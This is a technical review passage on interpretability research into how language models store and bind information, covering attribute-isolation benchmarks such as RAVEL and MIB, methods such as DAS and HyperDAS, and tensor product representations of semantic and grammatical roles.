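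The SAE in this comparison was an early one, with 16,384 features trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, so its poor results are weak evidence about newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL for SAEs by training a mask to choose which feature values to transfer from Tokyo to Paris. Matryoshka SAEs did best among the designs they compared. The researchers caution, though, that changing a few important features can change an answer even when many other features also carry the concept. Success on RAVEL therefore doesn't show that an SAE has gathered everything about a city's country into a few features. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with partly random directions edited facts about cities as well as fully trained ones did, which is another reason for caution.

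### Newer models and a fairer baseline

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran a shorter version of the city test on Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with only continent, country and language. Half of their questions ask about the edited attribute, so the answer should change to the other city's value, and half ask about another attribute, so it should stay the same. The score is the share of questions with the right outcome. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, later repeated the test with random subspaces of the same size as those that DAS had used. These are the results for Gemma, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

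| What the edit replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |
| Random subspace | 61 (62) | 50 (51) | 55 (55) |
| Principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Selected coordinates | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |

The random subspaces score about what we'd expect from an edit that changes nothing. Half the questions require no change, and some of the others have the same answer for both cities, most often those about continents, because there are so few continents.

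Compared with this baseline, the results look weaker than they do as raw percentages. For country and language, swapping SAE features did no better, averaged over layers, than swapping a random subspace. Even at its best layer, DAS closes only about a third of the gap between the random score and 100% for those two attributes, compared with about 60% for continent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can be located and separated, but "partly separated" would be a fairer description for country and language, at least for the methods and models they tried.

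Both comparisons fix the token in advance or try only a few candidates. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the token. The network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's hidden states for both texts, picks the tokens to take information from and write it to, and adjusts the subspace to suit the attribute. On cities in Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS raised the cause score from 55.8% with multi-task DAS to 70.8%, and the isolation score from 77.9% to 93.9%. A version that had to treat the two texts symmetrically scored slightly higher on average, with 76.9% for cause and 90.9% for isolation.

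This is a large improvement on both requirements, though it takes about 2.4 times the training compute. The improvement suggests that some of the apparent entanglement came from editing at the wrong token. However, the symmetric version was less robust, and its cause score for cities fell to 16.8% when the researchers trained one network for all kinds of entity, including cities and verbs.

Muratore and Mathis tried to train without the correct answers that DAS needs. The researcher only lists the possible answers, and the model's own probabilities for them serve as the target. If the question is about the edited attribute, the probabilities for Paris should become those for Tokyo. Otherwise, they should stay the same. The method matched DAS on multiple-choice questions but trailed it on all three city attributes in both models. One likely reason is that the model's probabilities were a poor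 target, since the most probable continent in the list was correct for only 43.8% of the prompts.

### When leaving the model unchanged scores well

Muratore and Mathis also found a case in which leaving the model unedited gets a perfect score. In another task from the same benchmark, the model completes a sentence about two people. For example, Mary and John go shopping, John hands over a drink, and the model should add that the drink goes to Mary. Methods have to locate two variables: which name is repeated, and the position of the repeated name. According to the benchmark's description of the task, changing only which name is repeated shouldn't change the name the model gives. An unedited model therefore has an accuracy of 100.0% on this variable, compared with 98.8% for DAS and 95.7% for replacing the whole output of the relevant attention head. On the position variable, the unedited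 model scores 33.3%. Mueller and colleagues had avoided the problem by scoring this task on how far the edit shifts the model's preference between the two names, but it can still affect anyone who reports plain accuracy.

A subtler version of the problem affects a result on language in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained multi-task DAS to isolate the language attribute in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 14.3% of its edits on held-out data had the intended result. They then linked each pair of inputs whose language subspaces could be swapped in both directions with the right outcome, and looked for densely connected groups. The groups they found consisted almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. About 98% of swaps within these groups worked, while swaps between languages mostly failed.

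Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the subspace distinguishes a few major languages but has lost the finer detail. The 98% is weak evidence even for that. Swapping the language between two Spanish-speaking cities should change no answers, so an edit that did nothing would also succeed. The failures between cities with different languages are more informative, and they are consistent with the low cause score for language in Llama2. Multi-task DAS seems to have preserved the other attributes largely by making edits that do little to change the language.

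The grouping is useful because it shows which swaps produced a score. An average over pairs of cities that mostly share a language would look excellent even if the method couldn't change a city's language from French to Japanese.

### Whether a trained subspace shows how the model works

A method that changes Paris's country and nothing else may still do so through a mechanism the model never otherwise uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). An example with three coordinates is enough to show the problem.

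Suppose the hidden state is (−1, 0, −1) for a French city and (1, 0, 1) for a Japanese one. Later layers add the third coordinate to twice the second, and output "France" if the result is −1 and "Japan" if it is 1. The model uses the third coordinate. The first also reflects the country, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the answer if it were nonzero, but it is dormant because it is zero in all ordinary text.

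Suppose we now swap the reading along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the ignored coordinate with the dormant one. The French city's state becomes (0, 1, −1), and later layers compute 2 − 1 = 1 and answer "Japan". The edit produces the intended answer, even though the coordinate that normally determines it still has the French value. The cities differ in the ignored coordinate, and the swap turns that difference into activity along the dormant one. Swapping either coordinate alone would not change the answer.

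DAS searches for any direction that produces the wanted answer, so nothing in the search favors the third coordinate. A high isolation score doesn't rule out the problem, because an edit through a dormant direction can leave the language unchanged. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in GPT-2, both in the task with repeated names and in factual recall. They also described a case where DAS found a credible subspace, supported by earlier analysis of how the network performs the task.

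In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DAS or RAVEL, argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it can reject explanations that its own proponents would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

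The reply is a good reason not to treat that definition as a final test, but it doesn't remove the worry. Muratore and Mathis, who use the same kind of subspace, accept that an intervention can succeed through a pathway unrelated to the variable it is named after. Someone who only wants to change the model's answers can still use a dormant direction, provided that it works on new inputs, but finding out how the model stores a city's country requires further evidence, for example that ordinary text moves the state along the part of the subspace that later layers read.

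HyperDAS shows how easily a more powerful method can exploit the test. Its second network originally had access to which attribute the question was about, so it could have learned to make an edit only when that was the targeted attribute. This would have given high scores for cause and isolation without separating any attributes. Sun and colleagues hid that information from the network, penalised it for copying one token's state to many others, and allowed only one-to-one swaps in the final evaluation.

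Even so, some of the selected positions are suspicious. For city names of three tokens, the version without the symmetry requirement usually took information from the last token of one name and wrote it to the second-to-last token of the other. A left-to-right model hasn't processed the end of the name at that position, so it often can't identify the city there. In late layers, the network sometimes wrote to punctuation marks in prompts formatted as data. These edits may work because later tokens attend to those positions, and not because the model stores a city's country there. The symmetric version usually selected the last token of the name in both texts and scored at least as well on cities, so it is better evidence that the information is in the name.

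Another response is to find the subspaces without training on the model's answers. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, rotate the hidden space and divide it into perpendicular subspaces so that, within each one, every state has a close neighbour. Points should lie closer together in a subspace for one variable than in one that mixes several, because the values of several variables can combine in many more ways. In GPT-2, the effect of changing one piece of information was much more concentrated in a few of these subspaces than in random ones, with a score of 0.71 against 0.21 on a scale where 1 is fully concentrated. Since the method isn't trained on the answer an edit should produce, it can't be optimised towards a dormant direction that produces it. It may not be able to isolate a city's country, though, because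 it merges subspaces that carry much of the same information.

### Why the maps are linear

DAS can only rotate the hidden state and swap some of the resulting coordinates. This restriction could be a problem if a model stores a property along a strongly curved surface. Sun and colleagues list it as a limitation of HyperDAS. The obvious remedy is a more flexible map that bends the space before the swap and bends it back afterwards.

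In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues argue that this would make success meaningless. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, sufficiently flexible maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also found such maps for language models with random weights. These models can't do the task with repeated names, but swaps using the maps reached 100% accuracy on it.

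If every city has a distinct hidden state, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table that puts each city's country in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map back can output any hidden state that makes the model answer "Japan" to one question and "French" to another. The map could therefore separate country from language even if the model does not.

A linear map has far less freedom, which is why Muratore and Mathis keep to one, but it still has some. Specifying a subspace of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space takes about half a million numbers, and 800 cities may not be enough to determine them all. Testing on unfamiliar cities and wordings helps, as does running the same search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, the result on the trained model is weak evidence of what that model has learned.

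### Whether country and language should come apart

Huang and colleagues found that country and language were among the hardest attributes to separate, along with latitude and longitude. When they trained DAS to change one attribute in either pair, the other changed too. The multi-task version of DAS reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. All five methods they trained on labelled examples had difficulty with these pairs, but language and continent could be separated. Because the methods have such different training goals, their agreement suggests that the difficulty lies in the model.

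In most text, the country is enough to predict the language, so a model could store only the country of Paris and infer the language when a question requires it. An edit that moves Paris to Japan would then change the language too, whichever subspace was chosen for "country", because the model would infer the language from the new country. This could happen even if the directions for country and language didn't overlap. Huang and colleagues' results by layer suggest that such inference is only part of the explanation, because isolation for edits to country rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. By the middle of the network, the model seems to have computed several attributes and partly separated them.

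The model also needs more information than the country to answer correctly about Montreal, where most people speak French, and Toronto, where most speak English. It is therefore reasonable to ask for complete separation of country from language, but not of country from continent. Montreal and Toronto would also make a cleaner test than Paris and Tokyo. Both are in Canada, so replacing Montreal's country with Toronto's should change nothing. If the model then answered that people in Montreal speak English, the supposed country subspace would have to contain information about language.

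## Who did what to whom

Country and language are both properties of a single city, but the meaning of "cats chase dogs" depends on how two participants relate. "Dogs chase cats" describes a different event with the same words, so a plain sum of word vectors would be the same for both. A network must represent which things are present and which position each one fills, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

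Language models evidently track who did what to whom, since they treat "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" differently. According to one account, they multiply a vector for each word by a vector for its role. If so, no fixed vector can swap the participants in every sentence. Experiments support this account for grammatical roles such as subject and object. It is less clear whether models also represent semantic roles in a common format, so that the chaser is represented the same way in active and passive sentences.

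### Multiplying words by roles

Adding a vector for each role doesn't show which word has which role. For "cats chase dogs", adding a subject vector to "cats" and an object vector to "dogs" gives a total of $f_{\text{cat}} + r_{\text{subj}} + f_{\text{dog}} + r_{\text{obj}}$, which is also the total for "dogs chase cats". A model could instead have an unrelated vector for every combination of word and role, such as one for cats as subject and another for cats as object. Zhang and McCoy consider this unlikely because natural language has so many combinations of words and positions.

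In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced tensor product representations, a way to encode which word fills which role in a sentence. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f$, and each role has a vector $r$. Their outer product, $f \otimes r$, is a table with $f_i r_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The sum of these tables represents the sentence.

For example, let cat = (1, 2), dog = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "cats chase dogs" becomes

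$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two tables differ, although their first columns are both (4, 3), the plain sum of the two words.

Finding out which word fills a role is called unbinding. It uses a vector $u$ whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with all the others. For the subject, $u$ is (1, −1). Multiplying the first table by $u$ gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is "cat", and multiplying the second gives (3, 1), which is "dog". For the object, $u$ is (0, 1), which picks out the second column. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others.

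A hidden state is a list of numbers and not a table. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore write the table out as one long list and apply a linear map $W$ and an offset $b$:

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_k f_k\otimes r_k\Big) + b$$

This is still a sum of vectors, one for each pairing of a word and a role, so it is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. But it also requires the vectors for different pairings to share parts. For example, the vector for cats as subject has to contain the same $f_{\text{cat}}$ as the vector for cats as object.

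### Why no fixed vector swaps the participants

Going from "cats chase dogs" to "dogs chase cats" changes the table by

$$\Delta = (f_{\text{dog}}-f_{\text{cat}})\otimes(r_{\text{subj}}-r_{\text{obj}})$$

The second factor is the same for any pair of nouns, but the first depends on which nouns they are and which comes first. In the example,

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding $\Delta$ to "cats chase dogs" swaps the animals. Adding it to "dogs chase cats" gives a subject of (5, 0) and an object of (−1, 3), neither of which represents cats or dogs. Swapping the animals back requires subtracting $\Delta$.

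Averaging over many sentences makes the problem worse. In a balanced set, every pair of nouns occurs in both orders, so each change has an exact opposite, and the difference of means between the original sentences and their swapped versions would be zero.

A linear map can still do the swap, just as a rotation could move every weekday forward by two days. In the example, the map keeps the first column and replaces the second with the first minus the second. This exchanges the role vectors and leaves the word vectors unchanged, which turns either sentence into the other. For 80 nouns, the possible changes span up to 79 directions, so a method that replaces part of the state would need a subspace of about that many dimensions.

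Replacing one participant is much easier. Changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" adds $(f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{doctor}})\otimes r_{\text{subj}}$, whatever the verb and object. Zhang and McCoy tested this in ModernBERT, an embedding model, and found that the changes in embedding produced by the same subject swap in different sentences had an average cosine of 0.89 with each other. Adding a single direction can therefore approximate replacing one particular subject with another.

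### A subject direction at the noun

These arguments apply to a state that represents both participants. The noun's own hidden state is a different matter, because it may mainly represent one noun in one role. If $\bar f$ is the average of all the noun vectors, the average state of subject nouns minus the average state of object nouns is

$$\bar f\otimes(r_{\text{subj}}-r_{\text{obj}})$$

This is zero only if the noun vectors average to zero or the two roles have the same vector. Otherwise, there is a shared "subject" direction at the noun. In the whole-sentence table, the shared part appears once with the subject and once with the object, so swapping the subject and object leaves it unchanged.

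The shared direction is only approximately right for any one noun. In the example, the average noun is (2, 1.5), and its cosine with "cat" is 0.89, so adding the direction at "cat" would move the word's state mostly, but not exactly, towards that of a subject.

In *Deep Subjecthood* (2021), Papadimitriou and colleagues trained classifiers to tell subjects from objects using the hidden states of nouns in multilingual BERT. The classifiers also worked in languages they had not been trained on, but their decisions depended partly on whether the sentence was passive and whether the noun referred to something alive. The classifiers had thus learned a blend of grammar and meaning, and shifting hidden states along a direction built in the same way could change both.

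To swap the participants, one would add such a direction at one noun and subtract it at the other. As with grammatical number, the edit would also have to happen before attention copies the roles to later tokens.

### Active and passive sentences in four models

Grammatical and semantic roles usually coincide in active sentences, where the subject is the agent, but not in passive ones. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* to test which kind of role influences hidden states more. They took 94 active sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four variants of each. In each sentence, either person could plausibly be the agent, so a model couldn't rely on common sense, as it could with a boy kicking a ball.

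They tested BERT, the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. In the last three they took the hidden state at the final full stop, and in BERT the state of a special token that summarises the sentence. They then measured the cosine between each variant and the original, and asked 117 people to rate the similarity of the same kinds of sentence pairs:

| Variant | Words | Agent and patient | Rank in all four models | Rank in human ratings |
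|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The author saved the lawyer" | Same | Reversed | 1 | Joint lowest |
| "The author was saved by the lawyer" | Same | Same | 2 | Joint highest |
| "The attorney rescued the writer" | Synonyms | Same | 3 | Joint highest |
| "The attorney was rescued by the writer" | Synonyms | Reversed | 4 | Joint lowest |

In all four models, the reversed active sentence was closer to the original than the passive sentence with the same meaning was, whereas people judged the passive sentence to be more similar. The models' states also depended heavily on the exact words, since a sentence about the wrong person being saved was closer to the original than a faithful paraphrase was. The results held across layers, and averaging the states of all tokens didn't change the overall pattern.

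This shows that syntax and word choice affect overall similarity more than semantic roles do, but it doesn't show that the roles are missing. In a tensor product representation, suppose all vectors have length 1, the two nouns have a cosine of $c$, and the two roles have a cosine of $\rho$. The cosine between a sentence and its reversal, leaving out the verb, is then

$$\frac{c+\rho}{1+c\rho}$$

If both cosines are 0.5, the two sentences have a cosine of 0.8, but unbinding still recovers each participant exactly. "Lawyer" and "author" are both occupations, so their vectors are probably fairly similar. The passive version also adds "was" and "by", which move its state away from the original's.

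Choosing a control sentence that shares few words with the original can produce the opposite mistake. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that models' states for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were more similar than those for sentences with unrelated meanings, especially in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the models represent some meaning across languages. But a model that ignored roles could pass the same test, because "cats chase dogs" and its translation are both about cats and dogs, while a sentence with an unrelated meaning usually isn't.

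### What a linear classifier can miss

A few units might represent semantic roles even if they have little effect on the overall cosine. To look for them, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 structures, such as "The woman was given the milk by the man" and "It was the milk that the man gave the woman". They subtracted one sentence's hidden state from another's and trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference whether the two sentences had the same agent and recipient. Each test used two structures that the classifier had not seen in training. They found little evidence of role information in any subset of units.

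This test could fail even with a model that represents roles perfectly. Let $\delta$ be the change in the state when the man and woman trade places. If the two sentences in a pair have the same roles, the difference between their states does not include $\delta$. If they have opposite roles, the difference includes $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, depending on which sentence comes first. With both orders equally common, the average difference is the same for matching and opposite pairs. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear classifier trained in the usual way can then learn only to make the same prediction for every pair.

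Fixing the order would not be enough, because $\delta$ depends on the nouns and changes from one set of sentences to the next. Denning and colleagues also tried joining the two states end to end instead of subtracting them, and got similar or weaker results. This has the same problem, because whether two sentences match depends on how their roles compare, not on either sentence alone.

Zhang and McCoy give an example of information that a network uses but a linear probe often fails to decode. They trained a small recurrent network to reverse lists of six numbers, which it did without error. A linear probe for the first number in the list was right only 58.7% of the time.

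Denning and colleagues had more success with attention heads in BERT. An attention weight sets how much one token takes from another. For each head, they used ten weights between the main words of a sentence, and in some heads these weights distinguished whether roles matched or were reversed across different sentence structures. They left out the other three models because those work left to right and have no weights from earlier words to later ones.

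The heads may have been easier to classify because their weights describe relations between words without including the words' own vectors. The weight from a verb to its agent can be high whether the agent is a man or a woman, whereas $\delta$ differs for every pair of nouns. This is evidence that BERT computes something related to semantic roles, but Denning and colleagues did not alter the heads to see whether BERT's predictions depend on them.

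### Fitting fillers and roles to language models

McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER to test whether hidden states have the structure Smolensky proposed. They first decided which words and roles each sentence contained. Training then adjusted the word vectors, role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared difference between the formula's output and the model's hidden states. Finally, they replaced the hidden states with the formula's output and checked whether the rest of the network still worked.

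They applied it to seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B, using sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" with 80 occupations and 16 verbs. In each model, they took the hidden state at the full stop in five layers and trained a separate network, the decoder, to write out the sentence from that state alone. The decoder reproduced every test sentence correctly. It also got every sentence right when they gave it the formula's output instead, although it was not trained on such output.

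The full stop therefore carries enough information to tell who helped whom, in both old and new models. But every sentence was active and had the same structure, so "subject", "agent" and "second word" always referred to the same word. The experiment could not determine which of these the role vectors represented.

When Zhang and McCoy measured the fit directly, the formula explained 90 to 94% of the variance for three embedding models, but only 64 to 74% for the full stop in the last layer of three language models. The lowest figure was for OLMo 2 13B, one of the models from which McCoy and colleagues could recover every sentence, so the formula can capture what the decoder needs while missing about a third of the variation in the state.

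They also used the fitted formula to build linear probes by unbinding, without training the probes on labels. In EmbeddingGemma, the subject probe was right 100% of the time and the object probe 99.8%. The two probes used the same word vectors and differed only in the unbinding vector. In ModernBERT, the constructed subject probe reached 89.6%, compared with 99.3% for a trained probe, so the shared structure is less exact there.

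McCoy and colleagues also tested longer, harder sentences with passives, relative clauses and subordinate clauses. They compared roles based on syntax with roles based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence. The position-based roles fitted the full stop's hidden state much better, even when the researchers trained decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words. The full stop's hidden state seems to store mainly word order, from which a later computation could derive the grammar.

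On these longer sentences, the decoder was more accurate with the formula's output than with real hidden states. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model implements the structure imperfectly and the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, but the formula also starts from the correct words and positions, so it can supply details that the hidden state has lost. A high score shows that the formula covers what the decoder uses, but it doesn't show that the hidden state contains everything in the formula.

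### Pairings that the fit has not seen

The formula could fit well by learning a separate vector for every combination of a word and a role. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues excluded some combinations from the fit. For example, certain nouns never appeared as the subject of the first clause, but did appear elsewhere. If the model's vectors for different combinations had nothing in common, the formula could only place those nouns by chance. With $n$ unseen combinations in a sentence, it would be right at most $1/n!$ of the time, or about 4% for four combinations.

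In the middle layers of all seven models, the formula did far better than that. This result depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the fit needs. In a preliminary test on three of the models, with five unseen combinations at once, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. The penalty is unlikely to have created the structure, because the same method failed on artificial networks that McCoy and colleagues built without systematic binding.

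Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on their three sentence-embedding models, leaving out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The explained variance was 97.3% for familiar combinations and 95.1% for unseen ones.

These combinations were new to the formula but not to the language models, whose training data probably included most of the nouns in both positions. Other researchers have found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often make mistakes when it is an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for the combinations it contains. A model could then bind words to their roles systematically in familiar combinations and still do badly on ones missing from its training data.

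### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

Editing is a stronger test than fitting. McCoy and colleagues give the example of turning "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer" by changing only hidden states. The change to a state that contains "clever" is

$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\big(f_{\text{clever}}\otimes(r_{\text{object adjective}}-r_{\text{subject adjective}})\big)$$

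The vector removes "clever" from its old role and adds it to the new one. It depends on the word "clever", but not on the doctor or the lawyer.

Applying this in GPT-OSS takes many edits. McCoy and colleagues assume that every token's state contains a trace of each earlier word, with a role vector that depends on where the trace is. The trace of "clever" in the state of "helped" has a different role vector from the trace of "clever" in the state of "lawyer". They therefore edited every affected token in all 25 layers.

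They tested the edits by asking GPT-OSS to put past-tense sentences into the present tense. An edit worked if the rewritten sentence had the moved words in their new place. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject, the reverse of the "clever" example, worked 98.0% of the time. Moving relative clauses worked 95.8% of the time, and moving prepositional phrases 89.2%. Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic expression, the same kind of edit as swapping cats and dogs, worked 97.8% of the time. The average over 31 kinds of edit, with 100 attempts each, was 90.3%.

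These results are good evidence of both cause and isolation, because the model has to write out the whole sentence and any damage to the other words would show. But the sentences came from fixed templates, and the researchers had to specify the roles in advance.

When McCoy and colleagues edited only the token they wanted to change, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word and to spread information about the sentence's structure over many tokens.

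An edit that moves an adjective might only be changing its position in the word order. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both moved "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" became "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" became "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

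For these sentences, each vector worked every time on its own sentence type and never on the other, whereas it should have worked on both if word order alone mattered. When relative clauses replaced the prepositional phrases and the adjective moved towards the start, the wrong vector worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other, compared with at least 98% for the right one. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical structure and, to some extent, word order in these tasks.

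### Why the results seem to disagree

Denning and colleagues found little sign of semantic roles in hidden states, while McCoy and colleagues could recover and edit sentence structure with high accuracy. The choice of models explains only part of this difference. McCoy and colleagues' models are mostly newer and larger, but they include GPT-2 XL, a bigger version of a model that Denning and colleagues tested. The choice of token explains even less, because both groups used the full stop in left-to-right models.

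The two papers used very different tests. Denning and colleagues compared whole states by cosine similarity, which gives most weight to whatever varies most, and their classifier had to predict whether two sentences matched. McCoy and colleagues' decoder had to recover the words of one sentence in order. It was a six-layer transformer, so it could use information that a linear classifier cannot. The same hidden state could easily do well on the decoder test and badly on the cosine and classifier tests.

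The two groups also looked for different roles. Whether "clever" modifies the subject or the object, the doctor is the one who helps. Moving the adjective therefore shows that GPT-OSS binds words to grammatical positions, but does not show whether it represents agents and patients. The finding that the full stop stores mainly word order even fits Denning and colleagues' results well, because "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" have the same pattern of positions, while the passive has a different one.

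Models can still get agents and patients right in what they write. GPT-OSS turned complicated active sentences into correct passives 94% of the time, which requires keeping track of who did what. It could have done this by applying a grammatical rule to the subject and object, without representing "agent" as such.

Zhang and McCoy gave models an active sentence followed by the start of its passive version, "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should continue with "linguist". They changed the linguist to an actor in the hidden states by adding the difference that the formula predicts. At each token and layer, this had almost the same effect as copying in the state from a real prompt about the actor, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models. The formula evidently describes the change of subject well, but a model can solve this task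 without knowing who sees whom, by naming the person the second sentence has not yet mentioned.

A better test would fit the formula twice to a mixture of active and passive sentences, once with subjects and objects as roles and once with agents and patients. If the second version fitted better in some layer and allowed edits that carried over from active to passive sentences, that would be good evidence of semantic roles. A good fit alone would not be enough because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, a more detailed set of roles can imitate a simpler one, so several sets may fit equally well.

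### Binding people to places

Models also have to bind things that a text introduces in pairs. After reading "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", a model should connect Alice with France and not with Thailand. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt found that models do this with what they call binding ID vectors. Alice and France share one binding ID, and Bob and Thailand share another. The state at "Alice" is approximately the sum of a vector for Alice and a vector for the first binding ID:

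$$h_{\text{Alice}} \approx f_{\text{Alice}} + b_1$$

This is binding by addition, which fails when a model adds everything into a single state. It works here because Alice, Bob and the two countries each have their own token, so the model can select the country whose binding ID matches that of the person in the question.

The difference between the first and second binding IDs doesn't depend on the people's names, so it remains after averaging over many texts. Feng and Steinhardt made models connect Alice with Thailand by adding the averaged difference at one name and subtracting it at the other. A fixed vector can therefore change a relation, as long as the participants are at separate tokens and the edit treats them differently.

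Later work suggests that the binding IDs largely reflect order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a small subspace that mainly encodes whether a person or object comes first, second or third in the text. Moving a state within this subspace changed which attribute the model connected with the entity. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2026) found that order becomes unreliable for items in the middle of a long list, where models also rely on the identity of the paired word and on more direct pointers to the answer. Editing only the order signal may therefore work for Alice and Bob but fail in a text that introduces twenty people.
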